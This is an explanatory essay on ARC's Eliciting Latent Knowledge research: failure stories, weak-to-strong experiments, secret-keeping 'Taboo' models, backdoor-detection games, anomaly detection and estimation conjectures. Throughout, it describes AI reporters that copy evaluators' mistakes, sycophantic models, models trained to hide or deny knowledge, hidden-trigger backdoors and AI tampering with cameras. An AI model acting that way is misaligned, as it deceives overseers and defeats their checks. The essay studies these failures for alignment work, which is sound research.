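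The breaker also needs the part of the network that tracks the diamond to be hard to translate. A fragment of Bayes-net reasoning somewhere in the network isn't enough. If one neuron reliably showed whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could just look at that neuron, however strangely the rest of the network worked.

The premise that failure on simple reasoning carries over is weaker, because a simplified test case can leave out what makes a method work. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have concepts like "theft" and "true" before anyone trains them to report anything. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes the hope that, if a model already has the right concepts, answering as its developers intended may be a simpler way to fit their feedback than learning all their mistakes. The breaker can give the Bayes net concepts as alien as they like, so this hope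 fails in the test case even if it is justified for real language models.

A builder who relies on familiar concepts isn't quite relying on messiness, so the example doesn't refute Christiano's premise about proposals. It does show that a proposal can depend on some other feature of real networks that the test case lacks. Under the criterion, the builder would have to state that dependence as an assumption, for example that the predictor's concepts stay close to human ones.

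Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that messiness may change *when* a problem appears. Their deliberately crude example is a method that works as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than a billion parameters. With a realistic, messy AI, it might keep working up to a trillion, because most of those parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world. The failure story would then correctly describe what eventually goes wrong but put the failure at a size 1,000 times too small. This matters most for the rounds on penalties, where the breaker often won by making the predictor bigger, because the method never fails in practice if nobody builds a model that big.

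### Working on paper but not in practice

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who commented on Christiano's 2021 post, had the opposite worry about toy models. He was afraid that solutions would work in the test cases but not in practice.

Let *T* mean that a method works in all the toy cases, and *R* that it works on real networks. Christiano's premises support

not *T* → probably not *R*,

while Shimi was worried about methods for which *T* is true and *R* is false. Both could be right. Researchers who reject a proposal because of a toy case, and expect it to fail in reality too, need Christiano's premises. Researchers who want to trust a proposal that has survived every toy case also need some reason to think that *T* makes *R* likely.

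Christiano replied that they were a long way from an algorithm that worked in all the toy cases, so they could keep learning quickly from simple examples for a while. He considered it an open question how close such an algorithm would be to one that actually worked, but he suspected it would have the right basic shape, especially if the researchers were good at thinking of failures. This answers what to work on first, but Shimi's worry still applies to any proposal that survives the toy cases.

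### Copying a supervisor's mistakes

In the central story of the ELK game, a reporter learns to say what its supervisors believe. To test whether real networks do this, researchers need questions that they can grade but the supervisor gets wrong. They often use a weak language model as the supervisor, train a stronger one only on its labels, and compare the stronger model's answers with the correct ones.

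Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the job of finding better ways to train the student. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. A student that is no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chat responses people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days.

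A score of 0.97 is an average, so it doesn't rule out the failure in the story. Suppose the supervisor answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the ceiling is 900. A student that answers 891 correctly scores 0.97 and makes only nine more mistakes than the ceiling. If those nine are cases where hidden tampering fooled the supervisor, the student has failed on the questions that matter most to the SmartVault's owner.

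The agents' success also didn't carry over to a much larger system. The researchers tried an idea that had scored 0.78 on small models with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and their production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspected they hadn't found the right way to draw out the larger model's judgments, but they also noted that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular datasets and models. Shimi worried about solutions on paper, but small experiments can evidently mislead in the same direction.

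Burns and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023, when they trained a strong pretrained model on the predictions of a weaker one. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. It did more than imitate its supervisor, even though it was trained to match the supervisor's labels. But *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* points out that students in such experiments avoid only some of their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues also found that students recovered the truth more reliably after some unsupervised training related to the task. This fits the idea that honest answers come more easily when the relevant concept is already prominent in the network.

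An inequality in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) shows what a student has to do to beat its supervisor:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Here misfit measures how much the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a leftover term. A student that copies every label has no misfit and makes exactly the same mistakes as the supervisor. To do better, it has to disagree with the supervisor, but ordinary training pushes it to agree.

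Theorists therefore look for what stops the student from fitting the labels completely. Some assume the student has more capacity than the teacher or stronger regularization, and others assume training stops before the student has learned all the teacher's errors. In the analysis in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025), the student's performance approaches the supervisor's unless something constrains the optimisation.

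Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for an ideal agent. If an evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn how those mistakes arise, every robustly capable agent will simulate the evaluator instead of being honest. The experiments don't contradict this, because a student that beats its supervisor hasn't fitted the supervisor's labels as well as possible. The theorem suggests that better optimisation could make copying more common, unless the builder finds a constraint that still works as models improve.

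People do make consistent mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which pretrained models are much better than people. Five human annotators gave perfectly consistent labels, but only 60% of the labels were correct on the test questions. Prompting a model with such labels did not elicit its full ability. The mistakes a student inherits also depend on the student, so a supervisor's accuracy isn't enough to predict them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyzes a theoretical setting in which students pick up only part of their supervisors' errors, and shows that changing the student can change which supervisor is best.

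An experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* comes closer to the case of a reporter that tells people what they already believe. A language model had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward was deliberately flawed, so that approving a wrong answer sometimes earned more than correcting it. The model's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it approved, was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after ordinary training, so training neither created the problem nor removed it.

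The researchers then added a label to each training example describing how easily the evaluator was swayed. When they tested the model with a label for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed, the false-positive rate fell to 21.6% on average, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The nine runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. In six of them the model learned to respond strongly to the label, but in the other three it remained sycophantic. The ELK report left open which of its two reporters gradient descent would find, and in this small experiment the outcome depended on chance.

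### Finding an opinion instead of the truth

A reporter could go wrong even without mistaken labels if someone's opinion is easier to find inside the network than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested two families of methods for getting true answers. Easy-to-hard methods learn from easy questions with reliable labels, as in the builder's baseline proposal. Unsupervised methods look, without labels, for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, for instance by giving contradictory statements opposite scores.

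The researchers gave a language model a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a note that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense usually by less than two. The researchers suspect that the character's agreement was more noticeable to the model.

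They found something similar with statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many separate predictors.

These results support one part of the human simulator story, since a method meant to find the truth can instead find what somebody believes. They leave other parts untested. The prompt stated the character's opinion outright, whereas the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from a video. Canavan and colleagues also didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model (train it further on new examples).

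One of their results is more favorable to the builder's baseline. They trained a simple detector on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The score is how often the detector ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. With a model of 70 billion parameters, the detector scored 0.87. No other method scored above 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they would be for a developer if tampering were rare. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the detector scored only 0.67.

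### Reading out what a model knows

Researchers have also built systems that closely resemble the ELK reporter. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first describes in words a network's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description, and the first gets more reward when the reconstruction is closer. This setup closely resembles the most popular idea in ARC's contest, a reporter that helps a second AI, and the breaker's reply about hidden codes also applies to it.

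*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes tests for knowledge that a model uses but can't or won't state. In one, the model reads English essays by native speakers of nine different languages, and the test checks whether descriptions of the model's activations reveal the writer's native language. That information could help the model predict the next word, just as information about tampering helps the SmartVault's predictor forecast the video.

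Autoencoders have already recovered some hidden knowledge. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers took the activations of models with a secret word, subtracted those of the original models, and had the autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained these "Taboo" models to give hints about a word without ever saying it. They also trained models that knew a user's gender but denied knowing it, and one that followed encoded instructions without revealing them. A smaller model then had to guess each secret. The best methods worked more than 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. In one of these methods, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply,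 such as "My secret is:", and let it continue.

Reading the models' internal activity helped less. When somebody asks for the secret directly, a model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may not reveal it. Almost every method failed on the Taboo models when the questions were direct. In an earlier draft, reading the activations seemed far more effective on these models because their training data contained little besides the secret, which left unusually strong traces. The researchers corrected this by adding unrelated conversations to the data. Experiments on artificial models can therefore also mislead by simplifying too much.

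Two similar projects were published earlier, in 2023. Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to give wrong answers in certain contexts, so that others could try to recover the models' latent knowledge. Roger and colleagues created benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering. These are closer to the SmartVault, because the task is to tell whether measurements look good for the right reason. Friedl and colleagues still recommend both kinds of test for future work on ELK.

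A model that keeps a secret differs somewhat from a human simulator, though. Cywiński and colleagues taught their models to conceal something that the models also used in other answers, so a change of context could reveal it. The human simulator isn't concealing anything, and writing the first words of its reply for it wouldn't necessarily make it consult the predictor.

A system that reads activations can also develop problems. An activation oracle, described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Such oracles have recovered secrets that researchers trained into a model, even when the secrets never came up in that model's conversations. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on activations from Taboo models can give an oracle a blind spot for the concept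 it is supposed to report. In the systems studied in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model it reads, so it has the same expectations about the world, and the study can't separate what it reads from what it would have guessed anyway.

Christiano and colleagues anticipated a problem like this in 2021. They argued that when a human concept corresponds to something very complicated inside a network, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure people hope to find. A secret word is a simple human concept, so success with Taboo models doesn't show that these methods would work in the hardest cases.

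### What counts as evidence against a story

If training produces a model that repeats its supervisors' mistakes in even one experiment, the builder can no longer argue that networks never learn to do this. But the breaker still has to defend the rest of the story, including the enormous predictor and the tampering that nobody can see.

An experiment in which a model answers honestly has less effect, because most failure stories are about later models. Today's model might be honest only because it isn't good enough at simulating people, or because its concepts are still close to human ones. Developers also can't simply wait and measure later models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that when people can't check a model's work, they have to predict how its training will generalise. Canavan and colleagues warn that people might not notice a method is inadequate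 until it fails catastrophically.

People who expect honest generalisation can fairly object that evidence then seems to count only for the breaker, and they can also point to some results. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from a large number of their responses, then tested how well a single stated probability captured those beliefs. For the best models, the single answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses. Weaker models summarised their own beliefs much less well. If this trend continues as models get stronger, it is some reason to doubt that greater capability leads to human simulators. However, the study could only detect beliefs that affected the models' responses, so it would miss any knowledge that had no effect on them.

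How much an honest result should count depends on what the failure story predicts for the model being tested. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that the story is true by

P(honest result | story is true) / P(honest result | story is false).

Suppose each test is certain to give an honest result if the story is false. If each test has an 80% chance of giving an honest result when the story is true, ten independent honest results cut the story's odds to about a ninth of what they were. If that chance is 99%, because the trouble starts only in much bigger models, the same ten results lower the odds by only about 10%.

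A breaker can therefore protect a story from almost any experiment by setting it far enough in the future. Christiano and colleagues' concession about messiness makes this easier, because it leaves uncertain the size at which problems begin. Opponents can best respond by asking the breaker to say roughly when the bad reporter should appear and what signs should come first, so that continued honesty could count against the story.

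Even then, the criterion doesn't rule out a story just because it is less likely. To rule it out, the builder would have to turn the honest results into a general claim about training and explain why the claim should still hold as models grow. Experimenters could test the explanation by predicting how often students will copy their supervisors at different model sizes, training lengths and numbers of labeling mistakes.

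## What it would show if no failure story could be found

Suppose the builder explains why a strategy should keep producing honest models as they grow, and the breaker can't find a flaw in the explanation. The strategy may be safe in every plausible situation, or the breaker may not have thought of one where it fails yet.

### "None exists" and "none found"

Adam Shimi drew this distinction in his comments on *My research methodology*. He first thought Christiano wanted a strategy for which no plausible failure story exists. That claim covers every situation in the set *W*, and Shimi guessed that nobody could establish it without understanding how the algorithm behaves. Later in the post, he realised that Christiano was asking for a strategy for which researchers can't *think of* a plausible failure story.

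How much a fruitless search shows depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose researchers start out thinking a failure story is as likely to exist as not. If a year of searching has a 60% chance of finding a story that exists, three fruitless years raise the probability that none exists from 50% to 94%. If the chance is only 10% a year, the same three years raise it to 58%. Both figures assume that each year's search is independent of the last, so they are too high if the searchers think alike and tend to miss the same things. Breakers have often found stories quickly in the ELK game, but this is weak evidence of how quickly they would find the harder stories that remain once a strategy has survived the easy ones.

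Christiano replied that the distinction wouldn't matter until they had an algorithm for which they couldn't think of a failure story, which felt a long way off in 2021. At that point, the researchers would switch to trying to explain why nobody could come up with one. A good explanation might be a strong argument that the algorithm is safe. If they couldn't find an explanation, they would have to keep looking for either a failure story or an explanation, and should give applied work more priority.

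Shimi compared the process to advice from Nancy Lynch, a distributed computing theorist. She and her colleagues would try to prove that a task was impossible until they got stuck, then look for an algorithm that did it, and so on. Christiano also works in both directions. If every strategy fails, he tries to combine the failure stories into one general story about why alignment might be impossible, and he would count that as a second kind of success. But failing to find a working strategy doesn't prove that none exists, any more than failing to find a failure story proves that a strategy is safe.

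Christiano didn't expect a proof of safety. At best, he expected convincing arguments, backed by some years of unsuccessful searching for a failure story. Experiments could still reveal a failure nobody had anticipated or, more realistically, a place where the real system didn't quite match the theory.

Wei Dai asked what else Christiano would do before letting such a system become potentially superintelligent. Christiano said he would want researchers to prove whatever key properties they could and to test the system on inputs chosen to cause trouble. He would also change the training procedure in ways that seemed as bad as possible but didn't violate the argument for safety. If the model then misbehaved, the argument would be wrong, even if the original procedure had always produced good models.

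### What happened in cryptography

Christiano used cryptography as his precedent for moving from stories to exact definitions. Besides semantic security, he also cited zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers studied these proofs using intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define either term.

Semantic security changed what counted as a counterexample to an encryption scheme's security. It requires, roughly, that an eavesdropper can't efficiently learn anything from an encrypted message. In an equivalent version of the definition, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which it was. An efficient program that guesses right noticeably more than half the time is a counterexample. Anyone can check this by running the program and counting its correct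 guesses, without having to judge whether the attack is plausible.

The later history of such definitions is less encouraging, as Wei Dai objected. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* describes a well-known case. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that attackers could decrypt messages in his system only if they could factor a large number, which is believed to be very hard. People called the system "provably secure", a term that MIRI considers misleading.

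Rabin's proof is correct, but its *W* leaves out attacks in which the owner decrypts a message of the attacker's choice. To encrypt a number, the system squares it and keeps the remainder after division by *n*. Take *n* = 77, which is far too small for real use. The attacker squares 10, gets a remainder of 23, and asks the owner to decrypt 23. The owner may return 45, because its square also leaves a remainder of 23. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker learns the secret factors, 7 and 11.

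Cryptographers disagree about how much such cases should worry them. Koblitz and Menezes criticised several security proofs and argued that the theorem-proof approach often had limited relevance to cryptography. Goldreich (2006) replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that their claims were "utterly wrong".

Christiano told Wei Dai that he wasn't sure why the comparison with security hadn't made him more pessimistic, and that it might if he studied cases in which people's analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, though, theorists can usually describe a possible attack on a practical system, and the trouble is that people don't give security enough priority. He also doubted that alignment was like security, because alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary.

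If Christiano is right about practical systems, their history supports telling failure stories even after someone has a proof. That history is less reassuring about an AI that can think of attacks no theorist has described.

### Explaining normal behaviour

By late 2022, ARC was looking for a general way to recognise tampering, so that it wouldn't need a new answer to every story about a dishonest reporter. It called the approach mechanistic anomaly detection. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how it might work in the diamond example:

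1. Researchers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. They find an explanation, π, of how the predictor's computation produces these predictions.
3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, they check whether π still explains the forecast.

Suppose π is the explanation that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but π no longer explains it, because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. This is true even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here someone carefully engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the same arrangement behind.

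This approach doesn't depend on training a reporter to prefer honesty to simulating a person. To defeat it, a breaker now needs a case in which tampering produces a good-looking forecast and no efficient method can detect that the mechanism is different.

Researchers can test particular methods with a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor in a model. The attacker trains the model to behave normally on clean data but to output large numbers on inputs that contain a hidden trigger. A defender then sees individual inputs and has to recognise those on which the backdoor caused the large output. In the hardest version, the defender must choose a detection method before the attacker chooses the backdoor. The attacker knows which inputs have the trigger, so the two can count the defender's mistakes. If the defender succeeded reliably, that would be good evidence that it is possible to distinguish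 mechanisms inside a model, whereas a defeat shows only that this method doesn't work.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that nobody has turned the general hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Some of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside for now.

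### The number test that makes mistakes

Christiano's best candidate for a counterexample came from number theory. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, he used the Fermat primality test, a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime. The test takes a smaller number *a*, raises it to the power *n*, and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes.

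For *n* = 7 and *a* = 2, the test computes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. For *n* = 9, it computes 2⁹ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, so 9 fails and can't be prime. Primes pass for every *a*, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers.

The smallest Carmichael number is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, since its only prime factor is itself. Someone who tested every number up to 560 with every *a* would find no errors and might conclude that the test is always correct.

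In Christiano's analogy, a number that passes the Fermat test is like a forecast of smiling people on camera. Primes correspond to forecasts in which people really are happy, and Carmichael numbers to forecasts in which somebody has tampered with the cameras. Suppose developers use AI to find a large prime with some extra property, but rely on the Fermat test to recognise primes. If the property is rare among primes and common among composite numbers, they may end up with a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans with good-looking forecasts could find one that involves tampering with the cameras.

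Mathematicians do have better tests. The Rabin–Miller test also uses smaller powers of *a*. When divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. If *n* is prime, 1 and *n* − 1 are the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1, so 561 must be composite.

But people knew the Fermat test for many years before they had a test like this, and Christiano saw no automatic way to get from one to the other. He could imagine gradient descent finding a predictor that works like the Fermat test, with no feasible way to learn the better one. Every strategy in the ELK report would then fail. Rewarding honest answers doesn't help if gradient descent can't find any procedure that recognises tampering. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, wouldn't help either if no efficient procedure existed.

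Christiano called this an "extremely weird situation" because, in a sense, the predictor itself doesn't know whether the smiles are real. The breaker would have trouble winning the ELK game with this case, since they have to argue that the model knows its answer is wrong. Christiano still counted it as a failure, because the AI would be disempowering people through creative, competent actions, and he thought the concept of "knowledge" was too vague to excuse that.

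He was less sure that the situation could arise. He didn't know of any function with two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient method could tell apart, and even primes and Carmichael numbers don't qualify. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect what a circuit does without being detectable. On the other hand, primality tests can show that a number has factors without finding any of them, so a computation can depend on a structure it never makes explicit. And a claim about every possible circuit is so broad that the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence for it. He gave a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim was true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

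Anybody with a calculator can check that 561 passes the Fermat test, but a proposed counterexample about AI is much harder to check because ARC hadn't defined "distinct mechanisms". Christiano acknowledged that people would have to spend a long time on vague philosophy before they could engage with the question, and that even then they might define the categories to avoid an awkward example.

If the claim turned out to be false, developers could still try to make tampering harder than doing the intended task. Christiano thought this might work for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems. But he found it frightening to imagine a world in which only physical defences stopped the most capable AI systems from tampering.

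### Heuristic arguments and coincidences

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a definition of "explanation". ARC couldn't require a proof, because it didn't expect anyone could prove that a complex predictor's weights make diamonds stay put. It turned instead to heuristic arguments, which often treat two things as independent until somebody points out a connection. In an interview, Filan (2023) and Mark Xu, an ARC researcher who worked on this, discussed the hope that a formal theory of such arguments would define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

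A heuristic argument, unlike a correct proof, can be overturned by a new observation. For example, about one number in 14 near one million is prime. If neighbouring numbers were independent, *n* and *n* + 2 would both be prime about once in every 200 tries, and so would *n* and *n* + 1. But one of *n* and *n* + 1 is always even, so they can't both be prime when *n* is greater than 2. This observation reduces the second estimate to zero.

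The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that whenever a heuristic argument fails, a more sophisticated one will explain why. Its researchers call this the no-coincidence principle, which holds that very surprising behaviour always has a structural reason. A counterexample would be a surprising pattern with no such reason. Critics would have trouble proving that a pattern has no explanation, because ARC can answer that nobody has found it yet.

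The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from February 2025, turns a restricted version of the principle into a mathematical conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit maps 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits. A circuit *C* has property P if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

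This would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of their outputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so the expected number of matches is about 1,024. The chance of no matches is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast program *V* that reads a circuit and a string of advice, then accepts or rejects. *V* accepts every circuit that has the property when given suitable advice, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. Without the second condition, *V* could accept everything. *V* doesn't have to verify a full proof, since it may be wrong about a few random circuits.

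A critic could refute a particular *V* by finding a circuit that has the property but that *V* never accepts. To refute the conjecture, the critic has to show that every possible *V* fails. One known circuit isn't enough, because if somebody can prove that it has the property, a new *V* can accept that proof as advice. The critic could instead prove that every *V* misses some circuit without saying which one, as Eric Neyman of ARC pointed out, and any mathematician could check that proof.

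People outside ARC can also build on the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that a slightly weakened version, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies an arbitrarily stronger version. ARC has experimented with small circuits, and Neyman reports that the ones generated by a method a reader suggested had the property because of obvious structure. This supports the conjecture only mildly, since the worry is about large circuits whose structure nobody can see.

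Even a proof of the conjecture would leave much of the original problem unsolved. It would show that good advice exists, but a developer would still have to find it. A diamond thief's effect on a neural network is also much harder to define than a row of zeros.

### Matching random sampling

ARC's work since 2025 has centred on another conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The talk *Low probability estimation* gives a simple version, which is that if people can estimate a quantity by random sampling, a "mechanistic" algorithm should be able to estimate it at least as well. Such an algorithm computes its estimate from the structure of the network, without relying on the assumption that inputs it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has.

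*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example in which a network takes *n* bits as input and outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. Now consider a mechanistic algorithm that starts with an argument that the average is 0 and has no other information about the network's structure. After the same 100 results, it should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no basis for extending them to the other inputs. This answer makes sense for a network that may have learned to look good whenever people test it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

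ARC hopes to use such algorithms to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower the estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to estimate the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸. An algorithm that used this structure could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

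The full principle is that for every network architecture *M* there is a mechanistic estimator *G*, and for every setting θ of the network's parameters there is a short explanation π, such that

E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]].

Here *x* is a random input, *c* is a randomly chosen context and ε sets how accurate the estimate must be. The left side is *G*'s average squared error. The right side is the error one would expect from running 1/ε² random inputs through the network, and *G* may take only about as long as those runs would. The contexts are included so that π has to help *G* answer many different questions about the same network, since otherwise π could simply contain the answer.

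A counterexample would be an architecture for which every mechanistic estimator has some parameter setting where it can't match sampling, whatever explanation it receives. Mathematicians can prove bounds on time and error, and programmers can measure both. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its researchers say they have strong enough opinions about what counts to guide their work, so an outsider with an unusual estimator might still need their ruling, as a breaker in the ELK game might need a ruling on "plausible".

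*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that doesn't depend on this word. It covers multilayer perceptrons with random weights, which are simple networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The method estimates a network's expected output by passing an approximate description of the units' activity from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. For a network with *n* units per layer and a fixed number of layers, it reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε², provided ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε².

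The theorem covers polynomial activation functions (the rules units apply to their inputs). In experiments on networks with a more common activation function, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage also grew as the events being estimated became rarer, which ARC needs for estimating the probability of catastrophes.

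The basic method dates from 2022. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), credits the details that made the method accurate to the decision to try to outperform sampling. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on the method's estimates. Judges in this contest can compare an entrant's estimates with the correct values, whereas those in the 2022 prize contest had to decide whether a counterexample needed a new pessimistic assumption.

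### From the worst case to the average case

In 2022 ARC was still explicitly looking for worst-case solutions, and valued even exotic counterexamples. Its later statements combine worst-case and average-case requirements:

| Statement | What it has to cover without exception | Where it allows averaging or a few errors |
|---|---|---|
| No-coincidence conjecture | Every reversible circuit with the property | Up to 1% of random circuits |
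| Matching sampling principle, main version (2025) | Every architecture and every setting of its parameters | Random contexts |
| Matching sampling principle, "train and explain" version (2025) | Every architecture and every training algorithm | Random contexts and the random choices made in training |
| Theorem by Wu and colleagues (2026) | Every fixed depth and choice of polynomial activation functions | Random weights |

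The "train and explain" version is closest to the standard that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used in its prize contest. Under that standard, a strategy could fail in an unlucky training run, but it had to work even if the breaker chose an unlikely world. Similarly, the estimator may do badly after a few unlucky runs, but it has to cope with any training algorithm a critic chooses. ARC researchers also want an algorithm that finds the explanation during training, using at most about as much computation as the training itself. They still care about competitiveness, but they regard doubling the computation as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

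The theorem about random networks is much further from the original criterion. A breaker can't refute it by describing one network on which the method does badly, because the theorem is about the average over random weights. It also doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights are far from random.

By 2026, Winer was introducing the matching sampling principle in its average-case form. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hope to extend this to difficult networks by describing each one as a typical member of some narrower group. For instance, an unusual set of weights might look ordinary among all the weights that a particular training process could produce. Winer admits that many of the ideas in this part of the plan are half-baked, and that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He would consider continued failure on simple examples "a huge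 red flag".

He also accepts that some worst cases are probably hopeless. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could explain the finished network. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears.

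ARC still aims to handle the worst case, since it wants estimates that hold up even if a model has learned to deceive people. But it no longer tests each idea mainly by asking whether anyone can tell a plausible failure story, and its main theorem of 2026 is about the average case.

### How the forecasts turned out

In 2021, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives every plausible failure story. He set no deadline, so the estimate can't yet be shown wrong. He based it partly on the observation that theorists usually either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't, though he allowed that worst-case alignment might be as hard as the most famous open problems in computer science. He also gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

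Early forecasts for ELK were a 50% chance that the worst-case problem was solvable and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it was hard. After the prize contest, one ARC researcher put the chance of a worst-case solution at about one in three. By then, ARC had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a simple trick but hadn't found a fundamental obstacle.

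At the end of 2022, ARC had a new research plan, and Christiano gave its central claim a 20% chance of being true and sufficient. The plan was arguably significant progress, but it neither solved the problem nor explained why no solution could exist. The forecast had given major progress within a year a 25% chance, so its probable absence is unsurprising.

In 2025, an ARC researcher wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest they had seen since first joining as an intern in 2022. Most of that progress came after ARC adopted the narrower goal of outperforming sampling. According to Winer's 2026 account, ARC still had no complete method for aligning a powerful AI and had set aside the part of its plan closest to ELK.
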